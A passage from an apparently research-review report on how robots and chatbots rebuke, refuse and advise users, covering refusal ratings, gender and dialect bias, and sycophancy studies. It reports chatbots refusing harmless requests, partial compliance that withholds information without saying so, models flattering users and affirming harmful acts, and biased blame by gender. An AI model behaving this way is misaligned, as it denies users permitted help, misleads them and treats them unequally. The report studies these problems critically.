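Participants gave few reasons for disliking the indirect replies. When the online experiment asked what else they would want to know about the situation, only five of the 200 mentioned the robot's wording. One complained that a teammate could not tell whether the robot had said yes or no. Another thought the robot knew the right answer but used the wrong emotional tone, and would not want to work with it. The researchers suggest that familiar language may seem insincere from a robot that has no real closeness with its teammates. The complaint about clarity is the most useful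 for designers, because a rebuke fails if its recipient cannot tell whether the robot refused.

The other comments show how much the wording leaves out. One participant would accept harsher replies if Riley had a history of such requests. Another wondered whether the robot was a man or a woman, and gender affects how people receive rebukes.

The effectiveness scores are also predictions, because participants answered one question about whether the reply was likely to address the problem. Nobody observed whether a rebuked person behaved better. The students who played Riley rated the blunt reply as harsher than the online observers did (4.95 against 3.83), even though the bad idea they read out was not their own. Rebukes may seem harsher to the person they are addressed to, but the two groups also differed in age and in how they encountered the robot.

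### How chatbot users rate refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%.

Users who gave these low ratings could have been punishing preaching, mistaken refusals or correct refusals. Preaching seems to explain only part of the penalty. Some replies in the data raised an ethical concern but still helped, as when a chatbot said it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula. These beat ordinary replies 27% of the time, compared with 13% for technical refusals and 4% for ethical refusals. The requests behind each type differed, so the comparison is rough, but users appear to mind losing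 the help much more than hearing the concern. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, which is hard to explain if users mainly dislike being lectured. Developers' rules against lecturing may therefore recover only a little of the lost approval.

Mistaken refusals explain some of the rest. An automated moderation tool found nothing objectionable in 70% of the requests that chatbots refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were for things like light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons on unflagged requests and 11% on flagged ones. The tool makes mistakes, but if users objected only to needless refusals, the 11% should be much closer to 36%.

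*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people also react badly to correct refusals. The researchers gave 480 people requests that were innocent or harmful depending on the assigned motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive, and they reacted more negatively when the chatbot refused a malicious request than when it wrongly refused an innocent one. They were role-playing, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to their roles. Still, the result is a serious problem for using satisfaction to decide when a chatbot should refuse.

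Users' dissatisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI responded well, even where no moral issue arises. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers from the AI than with refusals to answer. Explanations raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still more satisfied with the made-up answers.

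Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred a kind of refusal called partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information, leaves out the details that someone could act on, and never says that it is refusing. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People disliked vagueness in a robot, but the chatbot's vague answer, unlike the robot's, still contained something useful. The online observers also had no use for Sam's paycode.

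Partial compliance has an ethical drawback that satisfaction scores are unlikely to reflect. A user with a good reason for asking may assume the vague answer is the best one available and never learn that the chatbot held something back. A chatbot could avoid this by giving the same general information and saying what it had left out, though some users would probably like that less.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users did rather than what they said. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in two large collections of real conversations to estimate how a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Of the 13 model and dataset combinations with precise enough estimates, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear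 effect.

This evidence shows how users behaved, but not whether they acted morally. A user who leaves may have dropped a harmful plan or opened another chatbot. Staying doesn't show that the refusal worked either. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate suggested that users sent more messages after a refusal, though it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes this possible increase to persistent users who tried the refused request again.

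Despite their unpopularity, ethical refusals remain the norm for harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used politeness theory to classify the replies of 16 models to 200 such requests. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 90% were explicit, and 39% also offered some safer help. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. These models have moved towards the direct, unsoftened style that politeness theory calls "bald on record". The study measured only wording, not whether users feel more rebuked.

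Developers may have kept ethical refusals partly because users are not the only judges. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two language models judge the same Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had judged. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, against 8% with users. Pasch takes no position on whether the models or the users are right. The models' verdicts may correctly credit good refusals that users resent, or they may only reflect the kind of answer their training rewarded.

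### Whether a machine should rebuke anyone

The main ethical argument for rebuking is that saying nothing can look like approval. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe how a robot can give this impression by accident. Many robots ask a clarifying question as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before they have checked whether it is ethical. If Riley asked for "the paycode" and the robot replied, "Yours or Sam's?", it would seem willing to hand over either. Jackson and Williams report that, in earlier experiments, such questions were shown to weaken people's sense that a moral norm applies.

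This is a good reason for a robot to object, but it does not show that the objection has to be harsh. Jackson, Wen and Williams expected that an open rebuke would make granting the student's request seem less permissible than a pointed question would. They found no meaningful difference. They did not test a robot that stayed silent, so their experiment cannot show whether either reply was better than none.

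The usual objection is that machines lack the standing to blame people. A person can lack standing because she does the same thing herself or because the matter is none of her business. A robot's case is different. Mott, Fanganello and Williams note that people expect to have more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and that many may want robots to leave rebukes to humans. Their participants and the later online sample still rated even the blunt rebuke fairly appropriate. This suggests that people will tolerate a robot's rebukes, but it doesn't show that the robot has the standing to give them.

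A machine can avoid much of the dispute by saying what is wrong with a request without blaming the person who made it. "That code is Sam's, so I won't give it to you" refuses and gives a moral reason, which requires no more standing than any other refusal. "Your request is unacceptable" also passes judgement on Riley. Defenders of harsher rebukes can reply that blame conveys how serious the wrong is, and that a proportionate rebuke gives people a chance to reflect and improve. That may be true, but none of the rebuke studies described here followed people for long enough to see whether they improved.

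In some conversations, condemnation is probably wrong whoever delivers it. Li, Wang and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals in their suicide and self-harm category presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and people considering suicide or self-harm may already feel ashamed. When asked for a method, a chatbot can refuse clearly without reproaching the person. Expressions of concern can also imply a judgement. When asked where to stab someone, one model recommended a mental health professional, which the researchers read as implying that the user was ill.

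Standing also depends on what the machine can do after it speaks. Participants in the online experiment asked whether the robot had authority over the team, whose values it enforced, and whether it would report Riley to anyone. Mott, Smith and colleagues conclude that designers should settle these questions about power and surveillance before they refine the wording. People may accept a polite rebuke much more easily from a teammate than from a machine that records what they say and passes it on to their manager.

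## How well-liked rebukes can follow gender stereotypes

People readily treat machines as male or female, even when a voice is the only clue, and one participant in the online paycode experiment wanted to know whether the robot was a man or a woman. People may also judge a rebuke by the apparent gender of the speaker or the gender of the person rebuked. If so, a developer who keeps the best-liked wording could end up with an AI that follows gender stereotypes. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) tested whether gender changes how people receive a robot's rebukes in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*.

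### A robot named Bob or Alice

The study reused the Battleship scenario from the 2019 experiment on tact. That experiment used Pepper, a robot with a narrow waist and a skirt-like lower half, and the researchers suspected that its feminine look had affected the ratings. They replaced it with Nao, a small humanoid robot whose body is less clearly gendered, and added their own gender cues. Half the participants saw Nao as Bob, with a male synthetic voice and blue subtitles, and the other half saw it as Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles.

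The videos again show a player asking for a hint or for a look in the absent player's wallet, but now one player is a man and the other is a woman. The robot replies with either a mild question or a strong rebuke, worded almost as before. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply, always with the same robot and the same person asking. After each one, they rated how likable the robot was and whether it had been too harsh, too direct or too polite. The researchers recruited 120 Americans online and analysed the answers of 118 (64 men and 54 women).

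Participants again wanted the rebuke to be proportional to the wrong. The effect was large, and this time they clearly thought the mild reply was not harsh enough for the wallet. The gender effects were smaller and more complicated. For likability, the effect of each factor depended on all the others, so the researchers analysed men and women separately.

Men liked the male robot, Bob, more after strong replies than after mild ones, and liked the female robot, Alice, less. There was fairly good evidence that their reactions to strong replies depended on the robot's gender (p = 0.002, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a thousand such studies). But none of the pairwise comparisons between individual ratings was significant, so the study didn't establish that men preferred strong replies from Bob or mild ones from Alice.

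Women, by contrast, tended to like the robot more when its gender matched that of the person it was refusing, although again no pair of ratings differed significantly.

The gender of the person who made the request also mattered. Participants thought the robot was too polite when it refused the man. When the request was about the wallet, they found its replies less harsh towards the man than towards the woman, but this difference was significant under only one of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. On both measures, rebuking a man seemed more acceptable than rebuking a woman. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to associate men with power and so to object more when a robot challenged a man.

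Jackson and colleagues suggest that people expect women to be nicer than men, so a female robot that rebukes someone breaks that expectation. People also tend to see men as responsible for their actions and women as deserving protection, which could make a harsh rebuke seem fairer when aimed at a man. But other results fit better with a preference for one's own gender. Participants tended to find robots of their own gender less harsh, and earlier research found that women favour their own gender more strongly than men do.

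Which explanation is right affects what developers who tune for likability will build. If people expect women to be nice, developers will tend to give every user a gentle Alice and a stern Bob. If people favour their own gender, developers will do better to match the robot to each user. That might be objectionable for other reasons, but it would not give female robots in general a softer manner.

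*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) casts doubt on the idea that people generally prefer robots of their own gender. The review covered 35 studies of humanoid robots with 3,902 participants. The robot's gender and the participant's gender jointly affected 16 outcomes, with a match helping in eight and a mismatch in the other eight. The robot's gender had no overall effect on any of 15 measures related to likability, but it did lead people to stereotype the robots. For example, people tended to find female robots warmer and better suited to tasks stereotypically done by women. So a robot's gender may make little difference to how much people like it until the robot does something to which they apply gender stereotypes, such as telling someone off.

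The 2020 study is too small to settle much. It had about 15 people for each combination of participant, robot and requester gender. A full analysis of five factors tests 31 effects for each measure, or 124 across the four measures. About six of these would pass the usual threshold by chance even if none were real. The results for proportionality are strong enough to hold up despite the number of tests, and they replicate earlier findings. Most of the gender results need a larger study, in which researchers should specify in advance which effects they are testing.

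### From ratings to personas

Critics could use these results to argue that tuning rebukes for approval would entrench gender stereotypes. This would require people to rate the same rebuke differently depending on gender, developers to turn those ratings into different behaviour, and users who encounter that behaviour to think more stereotypically as a result. Jackson and colleagues provide some evidence about the ratings. They did not study what developers do with them, so that part of the argument is an inference, though a plausible one.

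Suppose a company sells an assistant with two personas, Alice and Bob. For each persona, it tests a mild and a strong rebuke and keeps the one users like more. The likability scores below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Invented case | Persona | Mild rebuke | Strong rebuke | Wording the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users prefer different wording from each persona | Alice | 3.9 | 3.7 | Mild |
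| Users prefer different wording from each persona | Bob | 3.8 | 4.0 | Strong |
| Users prefer strong wording from both, but more so from Bob | Alice | 3.6 | 3.8 | Strong |
| Users prefer strong wording from both, but more so from Bob | Bob | 3.6 | 4.1 | Strong |

In the upper two rows, users' preferences differ only slightly, but under the company's rule Alice never gives a strong rebuke and Bob always does. This can happen even if nobody at the company holds a stereotype or notices the pattern. The ratings in the lower two rows also depend on gender, yet both personas get the same wording. So biased ratings lead to biased personas only if the bias changes which wording is rated highest.

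The men's ratings in the 2020 study weakly suggest the upper case, but the pairwise differences that would show it are missing. The women's ratings followed a different pattern, so a company that averaged over all its users might find no preference. But companies that pick the highest score do not always check whether the difference is significant. A company could give Alice and Bob different manners because of noise in a small test, though noise would make Alice the harsher one about as often as Bob.

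In the invented example, the company could avoid this problem by using the strong rebuke for both personas. Its average score would fall only slightly, from 3.95 to 3.85, and the female persona would no longer be softer than the other about the same wrong.

Human-likeness scores, as well as likability scores, could push designers towards stereotypes. Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 329 people a picture of a masculine or a feminine robot. Some also read a description of its personality, which was either independent and decisive or gentle and kind. People judged the robot to be more human-like when its personality matched the stereotype for its apparent gender. A company that wanted its robots to seem human would have a reason to make the feminine ones gentle, whatever users thought of their rebukes. The researchers point out that designers can also deliberately mismatch personality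 and apparent gender to challenge the stereotype.

### Whether a biased robot changes how people think

The last part of the argument is that people who use such machines will come to hold stronger stereotypes. Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, found something similar with a robot that favoured men, although the robot never spoke or rebuked anyone.

Researchers put 66 students into 33 teams of one man and one woman, who debated the regulation of television content for about three and a half minutes. The moderator was a simple robotic object that looked nothing like a person. It turned towards whoever should speak, and at the end towards the winner. The researchers told the students that it had learned from many real debates moderated by humans, but had scripted its behaviour themselves. In one version it gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds,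 then declared him the winner. In another it favoured the woman in the same way. In the third it gave both the same time and declared a tie.

Afterwards, each student took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one part, male names shared a key with words about leadership, such as "ambitious", and female names with words about support, such as "helpful". The other part reversed the pairings. People who associate leadership with men should be slower with the reversed pairings.

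| Robot's behaviour | Average time, pairings against the stereotype | Average time, pairings that fit the stereotype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the man | 1,147.3 ms | 976.4 ms | 170.9 ms |
| Favoured neither | 1,099.6 ms | 1,026.2 ms | 73.4 ms |
| Favoured the woman | 926.1 ms | 956.7 ms | -30.6 ms |

The stereotype was strongest among students who had met the robot that favoured men, and disappeared among those who had met the one that favoured women. Only four of the 66 students attributed the robot's behaviour to bias, all of them in debates where it had favoured the woman. About two thirds of those who met a biased robot called it objective, including some who said that both speakers had received equal time. People who don't notice a bias cannot correct for it or complain about it in their ratings.

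But the evidence is limited. The 22 students in each group came from only 11 debates, and the comparisons with the neutral robot were close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.04 and 0.05). Because the students took the test only after the debate, the groups may have differed from the start. Hitron and colleagues also measured the effect immediately, so it may have faded within the hour. The test measured associations between names and words, not whether the students treated women worse.

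The larger difficulty is that this robot discriminated between two people in front of it. A gentle Alice and a stern Bob might each treat every user alike, so users would have to pick up the stereotype from the contrast between the two personas, or from Alice's manner alone. They could, but the debate experiment did not test this. Perugia and Lisy list the general question of whether stereotyping robots affects people's attitudes towards other people as a gap in the research.

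### Female robots that answer back

The argument also assumes that users will punish a female persona for being firm. Researchers in Stockholm tested this assumption in response to a UNESCO report that criticised female-voiced digital assistants for staying obliging when users insulted them. Soft female personas were already on the market by then, though companies may have chosen them for reasons other than user ratings.

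For Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 watched a video of a female robot called Sara. Sara encourages two young people to study robotics, says it would especially like to work with girls, and adds that "the future is too important to be left to men". The young man in the video then insults the robot. In the version for older pupils, he tells it to shut up and says that girls should be in the kitchen. The robot gives one of three replies:

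- It refuses to engage: "I won't respond to that." Apple's Siri gave this answer to insults at the time.
- It gives a reason: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- It attacks him: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

Girls found the female robot most credible when it answered a sexist remark with a reason, less credible when it counterattacked, and least credible when it refused to engage. Credibility included expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill. Boys' ratings did not differ significantly between the replies. A developer who chose the reply by its credibility score would have picked the reasoned one, which went against the stereotype because the female robot openly disagreed.

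The counterattack also shows why a rebuke should not be judged on credibility alone. Girls found it more credible than refusing to engage, but their interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4 after they watched it. Winkle and colleagues suggest that some girls may have imagined the robot berating them too. Boys' interest fell significantly when the robot gave a reason, but it fell about as much when the robot refused to engage, so the argument itself was probably not the cause.

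Boys who heard the reasoned reply also became slightly less likely to agree that girls find computer science harder than boys do. This was encouraging, but the result came from 41 boys who had just watched a short video, and it did not replicate in the follow-up study with adults.

That study, *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (Winkle, Jackson and colleagues), showed the videos to 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants again found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it refused to engage, with no sign that this depended on their gender or country. The evidence on the counterattack was inconclusive, although the paper's discussion treats the reasoned reply as better than both alternatives. Watching the robot did not meaningfully change participants' bias.

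The adults also chose how Sara should respond to such behaviour. The most popular choice in all three countries was to show understanding without apologising, as in "I understand why you might feel that way." In the United States, 82% of women and 63% of men chose it. No woman in the United States or Sweden wanted the robot to apologise, but about a quarter of the women in Japan did. These answers could lead a developer to build a much gentler Sara than the credibility scores would. The comparison is incomplete, because the reasoned reply was not one of the options. Still, the persona a company builds may depend on which question it asks its users, and tuning by country could produce an apologetic female robot in one market and not in another.

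Neither of these studies included a male robot, so they can't show whether people judged Sara more harshly for being female. Three members of the Stockholm team later worked on an experiment in which about 350 adults watched videos of a male or a female robot challenging a stereotype, either that women are unsuited to science and technology or that men are unsuited to childcare. When the robot had only introduced itself, its gender made no difference to how credible or likable people found it. The female robot seemed somewhat less credible after it spoke up for women in science, though this result was of borderline significance. People also expected the male robot to have more impact on society.

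Designers who want to reduce stereotypes therefore face a dilemma. If a male robot is more persuasive on the subject, choosing it may change more minds, but it also accepts the idea that people should listen to men. The researchers raised this concern, but also suggested that a male robot could break stereotypes by, for instance, doing work that people usually associate with women. Their videos did not change participants' own bias with either robot, so designers would not yet lose much persuasive power by choosing a robot that isn't male.

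These experiments count against the idea that users will always punish a firm female persona, but they contradict the 2020 results less directly than they might seem to. The reply that did best was a calm correction with a reason, whereas the strong reply in the Battleship videos told people they were wrong to ask. Users may therefore accept a female robot that argues but still dislike one that scolds. They may also find it more acceptable for a robot to object to an insult, as Sara did, than to a request for a hint.

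### How language models treat men and women

Chatbots usually have less information about a user than a robot in the room would, but people who ask for moral advice often reveal their gender with phrases like "my girlfriend" or "as a father." Recent studies have found that language models then judge men more harshly, and the Battleship participants leaned the same way.

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user admits to behaving badly and asks for the AI's opinion. In one, the user runs a small apiary with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each scenario had a version from a man and a version from a woman. Ten models answered both, and an AI judge scored how much each answer blamed or sympathised with the user.

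In conflicts between couples, the answers put the full blame on men about 83% of the time and on women about 60% of the time. Men also received more condemning words and less empathy. The gap in full blame appeared in all ten models, but its size varied. It was 37 percentage points for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 22 for GPT-5.4, and less than 8 for Kimi-2.5, whose answers blamed nearly everyone.

The couples' scenarios change the gender of both the wrongdoer and the victim, so the models might be harsher towards men who wrong their partners or more protective of women who are wronged. In Si and colleagues' scenarios about conflicts in public, which leave the other person's gender open, the gap in full blame was only about 6 points. The scoring may also have added to the gap, since the AI judge, Gemini-3-Pro, was one of the models under test. If it shares the bias, it may rate the same sentence as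 harsher when it is addressed to a man.

In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 11,270 quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole in four versions each, so that the narrator and the other person could each be a man or a woman. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault. When the narrator was a woman, the odds of blame fell by between 9% and 52%, depending on the model. When the other person was a woman, the odds were between 2.7 and 9.2 times as high as when that person was a man. The models were somewhat more lenient towards women, but much more protective of them.

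In one quarrel, the narrator is a man who refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will pay for the extra rent and debt. All four models rated him not at fault when the partner was a boyfriend, but three rated him at fault when the partner was a girlfriend. One of those three responses criticized him for judging whether her degree would be profitable without considering her interests. The switch from a gay couple to a straight one can't explain the overall pattern, because changing the partner from a man to a woman raised blame by about as much when the narrator was a woman and the couple went from straight to lesbian.

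The models rarely blamed anyone, so even a large increase in the odds of blame changed few verdicts. Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, and between 64% and 73% of those changes favoured women. A single user would be unlikely to notice, but across millions of conversations, many men and women would receive different answers about the same conduct.

The harsher answer is not always wrong. In some quarrels, a model blamed the narrator only when the other person was a woman. Reddit voters had blamed the narrator in a disproportionate share of these quarrels. In some of them, the model had probably been too easy on the narrator when the wronged person was a man. If so, the model should take harm to men more seriously, not excuse more harm to women.

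A defender of the models could also say that gender is sometimes relevant. Physical threats by a man against his girlfriend are, on average, more dangerous than the reverse, and an adviser may reasonably respond to them with more urgency. That could justify some of the difference in scenarios about coercion or violence, but not in those about money for the bees or the rent near a university.

These findings show that systems people use for advice already apply unequal moral standards. Developers who rely on satisfaction scores may not detect this, because each user sees only one version. The findings do not show that approval ratings caused the bias, since models could have learned it from text people wrote long before anyone rated a reply. They also concern the gender of the user and the other person, not the gender of the AI's persona, so they provide little evidence about a gentle Alice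 and a stern Bob.

The size of such effects may also depend on how researchers question the model. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested 550 sentences in 27 versions each, varying gender and pronouns, and found that these small changes affected whether models judged the sentences fair. It also describes earlier work in which the same model looked neutral when choosing from a list of options and biased when writing freely, or the reverse. A company that tests its chatbot with multiple-choice questions may therefore learn little about the advice the chatbot gives in conversation.

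### Dialect and the reward model

Users reveal more than their gender, since their spelling and grammar can suggest where they come from and sometimes their ethnicity. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models chose adjectives for people who spoke different kinds of English. All ten leaned towards negative adjectives when the speaker of African American English was a possible roommate, and nine did when the speaker was a neighbour. The models came from several parts of the world, so a company can't avoid the problem simply by choosing one developed outside the United States.

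In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in reward models by comparing matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the texts in African American Language, and they often gave those texts lower scores. This finding is closer to the problem of approval than the gender studies are, because the bias is in the component that determines which replies count as good.

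The lower scores may partly reflect the preferences of the people whose comparisons trained the reward models. But the drop in accuracy means the reward models also mispredicted what people wanted. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to avoid replying in the dialect even to users who would prefer it. Mire and colleagues ask what language models should do with African American Language. The answer isn't obvious, since some users might welcome a reply in their own dialect and others might find it patronising.

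Neither dialect study tested moral advice. A model that associates a dialect with bad character might be more likely to judge speakers of that dialect at fault in a quarrel, or might rebuke them more harshly for the same request. Researchers could test this by reusing the quarrels from the gender studies and changing the narrator's dialect instead.

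## What affirming advice does to the people who trust it

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's opinions of moral advice, and few measured its effects on them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both. When an AI told people that they had done nothing wrong, they trusted it more and were less willing to apologise than people whose AI disapproved.

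### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers began by testing 11 language models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three collections of text: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. For each collection, they calculated the action endorsement rate. This is the share of replies that affirm what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that are clearly affirming or clearly non-affirming.

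On average, the models affirmed 51% of the Reddit writers and 47% of the harmful acts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one Reddit user who hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

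The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points rather than a ratio. On the general requests, human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time, and The Decoder reads the paper's charts as showing rates 38 to 55 points higher for the models. The average gap on these requests was 48 points, so the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate.

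The 87% rate leaves out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, the researchers could count only 885 replies to the general requests, fewer than a third of the total. A person who asks a chatbot for advice is therefore much less than 87% likely to hear explicit approval.

On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the writer 51% of the time on average, which could mean that they favour the user or that they judge quarrels badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the voters had blamed, so the human rate was 0% by design, and a chatbot that answered at random would have scored 50%. The general requests are better evidence of favouritism, because humans affirmed some of those users and the models affirmed far more.

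### What the affirmation changed

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the voters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had found the writer not at fault. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the voters, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with an AI that had been instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their actions.

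The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving versions, in points on scales with a maximum of 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
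| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After affirming replies, people's belief that they were in the right was 62%, 43% and 25% higher in relative terms, and their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. They rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they also reported 6% to 8% more performance trust, 6% to 9% more moral trust, and a 13% stronger intention to return. A developer who chose between the two versions by quality, trust or intention to return would have kept the affirming one, even though it left people less willing to make amends.

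The affirming AI affected people's judgement least when the conflict was real. The reported figures imply that people who had discussed their own conflict with it still averaged about 4.4 out of 7 for willingness to repair the conflict. That is slightly above the middle of the scale, so the average user was not unwilling to make amends.

The messages to the other person came closest to actual behaviour. In them, 75% of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. But the recipient was imaginary, and apologising is much easier when nobody will read the apology.

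Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies work partly by focusing people on themselves, since these replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The comforting reply to the user who told her friend's secret also didn't mention whether the friend had wanted anyone else to know.

### Tone, labels and apparent objectivity

The researchers tested whether making the chatbot sound less like a friend would reduce the harm. They wrote each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters, according to Fortune (2026).

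The estimates suggest that affirming people increased their moral trust in the adviser when its replies were neutral in tone, but hardly at all when they were warm. If so, a warm adviser could tell people they were wrong without seeming much less ethical to them. The result only just reached statistical significance, though, and needs to be replicated.

Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them from its influence either. In the second experiment, participants read the same AI-written replies, but half believed that a person had written them. Those who knew the source was an AI trusted it less, by 1.09 points on moral trust and 0.56 points on performance trust, but the replies influenced them just as much. Earlier research on AI advisers found the same pattern.

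In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an affirming AI, with or without a banner above the chat. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong" reduced moral trust, how objective the chatbot seemed and people's intention to return, but did not detectably change how right they felt they were or whether they meant to make amends.

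The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit warning lowered moral trust by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the confidence interval for its effect on feeling in the right included a drop of 0.19, so the warning may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. Even so, a benefit that small would do little to protect users from a chatbot that approves of whatever they did.

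Some people also mistook approval for impartiality, describing the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their written reflections, 7% of people who chatted with it called it unbiased or something similar, compared with 8% of those who chatted with the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the source, affirmation also had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Apparent objectivity may make flattery more persuasive, but the researchers measured this impression rather than varying it, so people may instead have considered the adviser objective because it had persuaded them.

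### The missing neutral adviser

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared approval only with disapproval. If one group leaves a conversation feeling more in the right than the other, the difference may come from the affirming AI making its users stubborn, the disapproving AI making its users contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. But without a neutral adviser or a group that received no advice, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the affirmation.

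Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming AI did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blame and perspective-taking are different from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but they would probably change too if affirmation alone had a large effect. Some of the gap in the original experiments therefore probably came from the disapproving AI.

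The same researchers also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Compared with people who used the neutral AI, those who used the affirming one became less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. The differences are small, but they are harder to explain as a reaction to being scolded.

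Both follow-ups share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent replication. The most serious independent challenge is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who gave 1,500 people tasks such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and updating beliefs on new evidence. Participants stated their initial leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and made a final choice. The AI was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it ended up less attached to their initial leanings than people who had no chat. Even a version instructed to be more sycophantic did not push people further towards their initial leaning.

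The economists attribute this to the useful information that came with the flattery. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a sycophantic chatbot always leaves people worse off than no chatbot. The result doesn't refute the findings on personal conflicts, though. People have little self-image at stake in a stock forecast, and a chatbot can contribute facts to it. In a quarrel, the chatbot usually lacks the other person's side of the story, which the user is unlikely to supply.

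The evidence on what users want is also mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, often because they felt it understood them best.

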